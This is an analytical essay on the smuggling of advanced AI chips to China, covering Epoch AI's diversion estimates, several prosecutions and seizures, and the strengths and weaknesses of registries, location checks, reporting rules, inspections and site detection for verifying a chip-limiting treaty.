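
Smugglers have taken many advanced AI chips to China despite the American export restrictions that began in October 2022. This smuggling is the best available evidence of how easily chips can go missing from the records. But it breaks one country's export law, not an agreement between states. No treaty requires anyone to register these chips, and selling restricted ones within China is legal.

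Chinese buyers of restricted chips have little to fear at home, so some leave records that outsiders can read. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes in China had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. If China joined a treaty limiting such chips, buyers who broke it would presumably stop documenting their purchases so openly, so investigators' present success is weak evidence of how well they would do under a treaty.

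### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of how much computing power had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025: the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch, a research institute, combined two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled. One started from chips that indictments and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted this figure for allegations that might be false, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had noticed. It assumed that investigators detect between 10 and 80 per cent of diversions, most likely about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate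 fraud. The estimate depends more on this assumption than on any of the data. Without the discount, 282,000 would imply a total of 2.8 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent, but about 350,000 at 80 per cent.

The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). Its central estimate was 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 for the first method.

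The two methods seem to agree well, but they share some cases and press reports. Earlier estimates don't provide independent confirmation either. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A later estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch's count of sellers follows the CNAS model.

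Two cases, concerning Super Micro Computer and Megaspeed, account for 89 per cent of the 282,000, so the estimate would change substantially if either allegation were badly wrong.

Nvidia said that authorities and journalists had found only insignificant diversion compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). But the alleged diversion amounts to about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement unless most of the allegations are false.

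### How the main cases came to light

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, a server maker. According to Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024–25, and that at least $510 million of them went to China. The FBI says that the defendants staged fake equipment to pass audits. One defendant, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge the company itself. The Commerce Department had stopped shipments to the buyer long before the indictment became public, so officials can suspect a buyer well before the public sees any evidence.

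The allegation against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, rests on comparing the chips it imported with those found at its sites. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's own checks had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 does not show where the chips went, and Epoch's model allows that none reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026.

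Later that month Bloomberg found the serial numbers of 72 restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese financial documents that placed the chips in a Shanghai data centre. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte, the Taiwanese assembler, matched the numbers to equipment it had sent to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The company said it did not know how the equipment had got to China. Investigators use the same kind of tracing for captured weapons, which also starts with a lucky find.

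On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport inspected a shipment declared as electrical components and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers.

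A mirror comparison suggests that larger quantities got through. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Differences in classification could explain part of the gap, as they do in the arms registers. But the comparison is more useful here than it was for Armenia's tanks, because even if a smuggler hides a shipment in Malaysia, the Chinese importer has no obvious reason to hide it from Chinese customs.

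### Five proposed remedies

The table separates false entries, such as a chip declared in Johor that is really in Shanghai, from chips missing from the declarations altogether.

| Remedy | False entries | Missing entries | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registry from the factory onward | Yes, if someone checks the entries | Yes, for chips the factory recorded | Proposed; manufacturers keep their own serial numbers |
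| Location checks built into chips | Yes | Partly: shows that a known chip has stopped answering | Bill before the US Congress; Nvidia requiring it of some customers |
| Reports by resellers and data centres | Yes, if two reports conflict | Yes, if only one side stays silent | New American rule in force; Malaysia planning disclosure |
| Inspection of serial numbers | Yes | Only at the places visited | Suppliers' checks and criminal investigations |
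| Detection of large sites | Roughly, by size | Yes, for large sites | Available to intelligence agencies and researchers |

### A registry and the chips it would miss

A registry would open an entry for each chip at the factory, record the new owner at each sale and close the entry when somebody scraps the chip. An inspector could then identify which chip was missing and who had last owned it.

The registry would depend on the honesty of the people who keep it. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over the illegal sale of 130 servers to Chinese customers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors described a senior manager at Nvidia as the central figure. An insider like that could create false entries or close genuine ones, so the factory's production records and proof that chips had been scrapped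 would need independent checks. A government that wanted a secret reserve could also order its own factory to leave chips out of the registry.

Companies would object that a leaked registry would reveal their purchases to rivals, and governments might object even more to a complete list of their computing centres. Marking chips would add little cost because manufacturers already use serial numbers. Keeping the entries accurate through several resales would be harder.

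Chips already sold are a more serious problem. By October 2025 Nvidia alone had shipped seven million chips from its two latest generations, according to a company disclosure cited by Epoch AI. Registering them would mean persuading owners to declare them, which would in effect repeat the baseline exchange that caused so much trouble in 1990.

Rapid growth makes this less of a problem each year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued and nobody retired old chips, the share of the world's computing power that predated the registry after t years would be:

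unregistered share = 1 / 2.5ᵗ

It would fall to 40 per cent after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three. But the old chips would still work, and more efficient algorithms would let developers do more with them.

### Asking a chip where it is

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make chipmakers verify where their advanced chips are and report suspected diversion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three verification methods in the draft: facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves. A company's statement is only another declaration, so the law's value would depend heavily on which method the government accepted.

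One way to check a signal is to time it. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so over a fibre link:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time / 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer, so an honest operator may fail the test because of a bad connection. Somebody could also defeat the test by extracting the chip's key and using it in another machine.

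Whether the industry can do this is disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But the company already sells monitoring software that can show which country a chip is in. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, found signals to be the cheapest of the three methods.

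Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its location technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This weakens the argument that tracking chips is infeasible, though customers who accept such terms are probably not the ones most likely to smuggle chips.

The bill was not yet law in early December. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety advocacy group, said there was up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the pending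 chip measures would pass.

Tracking would show where a chip was but could not turn it off. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online. This would make smuggled chips much less useful, but whoever issued the licences would gain power over other countries' data centres, as might anyone who broke into the licensing system. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action through such a mechanism. In a treaty between rivals, that would let each party veto switching off its own chips.

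Old chips are a problem here too. Some may be able to run new software, but those without secure hardware may need external monitoring devices or replacement. A chip kept permanently offline would not respond. If it had been registered, the lack of response would show that it was missing, but a broken chip would also fail to respond.

### Reports and serial numbers

The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers chips that stay outside China but serve Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for chips going to any data centre that will provide a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters are expected to keep records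 of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre won't supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter files reports. The rule also burdens honest buyers. After it appeared, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

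The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its customer records. He had also said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Officials could then compare a supplier's deliveries with the chips a data centre declares, and those chips with the electricity it uses. The newspaper also says that the government admits it has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips, although Malaysia has required permits for exporting and transshipping American AI chips since 2025. Either the permit rule has gaps or the government doubts that it is enough.

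Paired reports fail when the supplier and buyer agree to leave out the same delivery, as happened with arms transfers. They also fail when both truthfully name a customer that is only a front for someone else. Tracing ownership through shell companies requires financial records, and cloud customers who have done nothing wrong may object to disclosing them.

Inspectors can test the reports by reading serial numbers. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips but 2,000 are missing. By the detection formula used for CFE inspections, checking 150 entries at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one chip is missing. But reading labels isn't enough, as the fake equipment in the Super Micro indictment shows. Inspectors would also have to authenticate each chip they check electronically and prevent the owner from moving chips between rooms during the check.

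Epoch's list of diversions also includes an order of 2,400 chips, large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. The list excludes attempts known to have failed, so the inspection apparently did not stop the diversion. The staff were there to check that the equipment had been properly installed. A treaty inspector would also need the right to return, because chips can be moved within days of passing an inspection.

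### Looking for the buildings

Unregistered chips can still be detected because they use electricity. Wasil and colleagues describe how analysts could look for large cooling units in satellite images, waste heat in infrared images, and unexplained demand on the power grid. Analysts could also convert a site's energy use into a rough estimate of its computing work, but this would detect only large violations, because chips differ in efficiency and other industries use electricity too.

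Owners can also make these signs less visible, for instance by building underground or beside a power station. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Searching from outside needs no access to anyone's data, but it costs more than reading reports. Detailed grid data could also expose other industries and military sites.

Another limit of outside monitoring is that it is better at finding undeclared buildings than undeclared chips in a known building. The Shanghai chips were reportedly in a known data centre, and its existence gave analysts no sign that some of the equipment was restricted. From above, a hall of American chips may look much the same as a hall of Chinese ones.

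### Two per cent of ten million

Suppose a treaty's inspectors count 10 million AI chips made worldwide in a year, and their count is accurate to within 2 per cent. The true number could be as high as 10.2 million. Someone could therefore hide 200,000 chips without inspectors detecting it from the count, though the uncertainty does not prove that anyone has.

The invented total is realistic. Epoch estimates that Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of two million H100s. If the missing 200,000 chips were as powerful as these TPUs, they would match 500,000 H100s, about three quarters of the computing power that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. If they could work together as efficiently as the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example, they would reach 10²⁷ operations, the highest of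 the proposed limits, in about two months.

A given percentage error becomes more dangerous as sales of computing power grow. When annual sales grow 2.5 times a year, 2 per cent of this year's sales equals 5 per cent of last year's and 12.5 per cent of sales two years ago. A small percentage error could therefore hide enough computing power for a training run that would have been among the largest a few years earlier. A registry would reduce the problem by replacing an estimated total with a list of individual chips, although inspectors would still have to check that the factory had listed every chip.

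The owner of the 200,000 chips would have to choose between a few large sites and many small ones. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 200,000 of them would need 140 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. That is more than 100,000 average American homes use. Each of four sites with 50,000 chips would need at least 35 megawatts, which a grid operator would notice.

Random inspections of declared sites would miss all four undeclared sites. If analysts used grid data to list 500 unexplained large electricity consumers, including these four, visiting 100 of them at random would give a 59 per cent chance of reaching at least one. Better intelligence would shorten the list, but inspectors would still need the host's permission to enter, as with challenge inspections under the CFE Treaty.

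The owner could instead put 200 chips in each of 1,000 rooms. Each room's chips would draw 140 kilowatts, less than a large supermarket uses, so power monitoring would probably miss them. Using all the rooms together for one training run would be much harder, because the chips have to exchange results frequently and connections between towns are slower than cables inside a hall. Scattered chips would be better suited to running separate copies of a finished model, which needs far less communication.

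Better methods could reduce the disadvantage of training on scattered chips. The American rule already adds together linked data centres that share work, and Baker and colleagues list large, decentralised collections of chips among the things that verification must rule out. The owner would still need contracts, maintenance and people in 1,000 places, and any of those people might talk.

### Are chips easier to track than tanks?

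The main advantage of chips for verification is still that so few companies make them. Epoch expects Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Ownership is also concentrated, with five American companies holding about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An authority with access to a few factories and owners would know far more about the world's chips than NATO knew about Soviet tank production. A treaty with China would have to include Huawei's factories as well.

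A hidden reserve of chips also loses its relative value quickly, whereas the T-34 tank was still on the CFE list almost half a century after it was built. To do anything dangerous on a large scale, the chips have to run for weeks, and their electricity use is a sign that a tank in a shed doesn't give.

After the sale, tanks are easier to track than chips. A tank has few lawful buyers, while chips pass through resellers to thousands of ordinary businesses. Chips are also small enough to ship among other electronic goods, and even large assembled systems can be diverted. *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued that a 72-chip rack was hard to smuggle because of its size and weight, but one apparently reached Shanghai.

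The most awkward difference from conventional arms is that chips can be rented remotely. Every serial number, location signal and power reading at a Malaysian data centre could be correct while a customer in another country trained a model there under someone else's name. Finding that customer would depend on the data centre's records of who was paying and what they were running, which a chip registry would not include.
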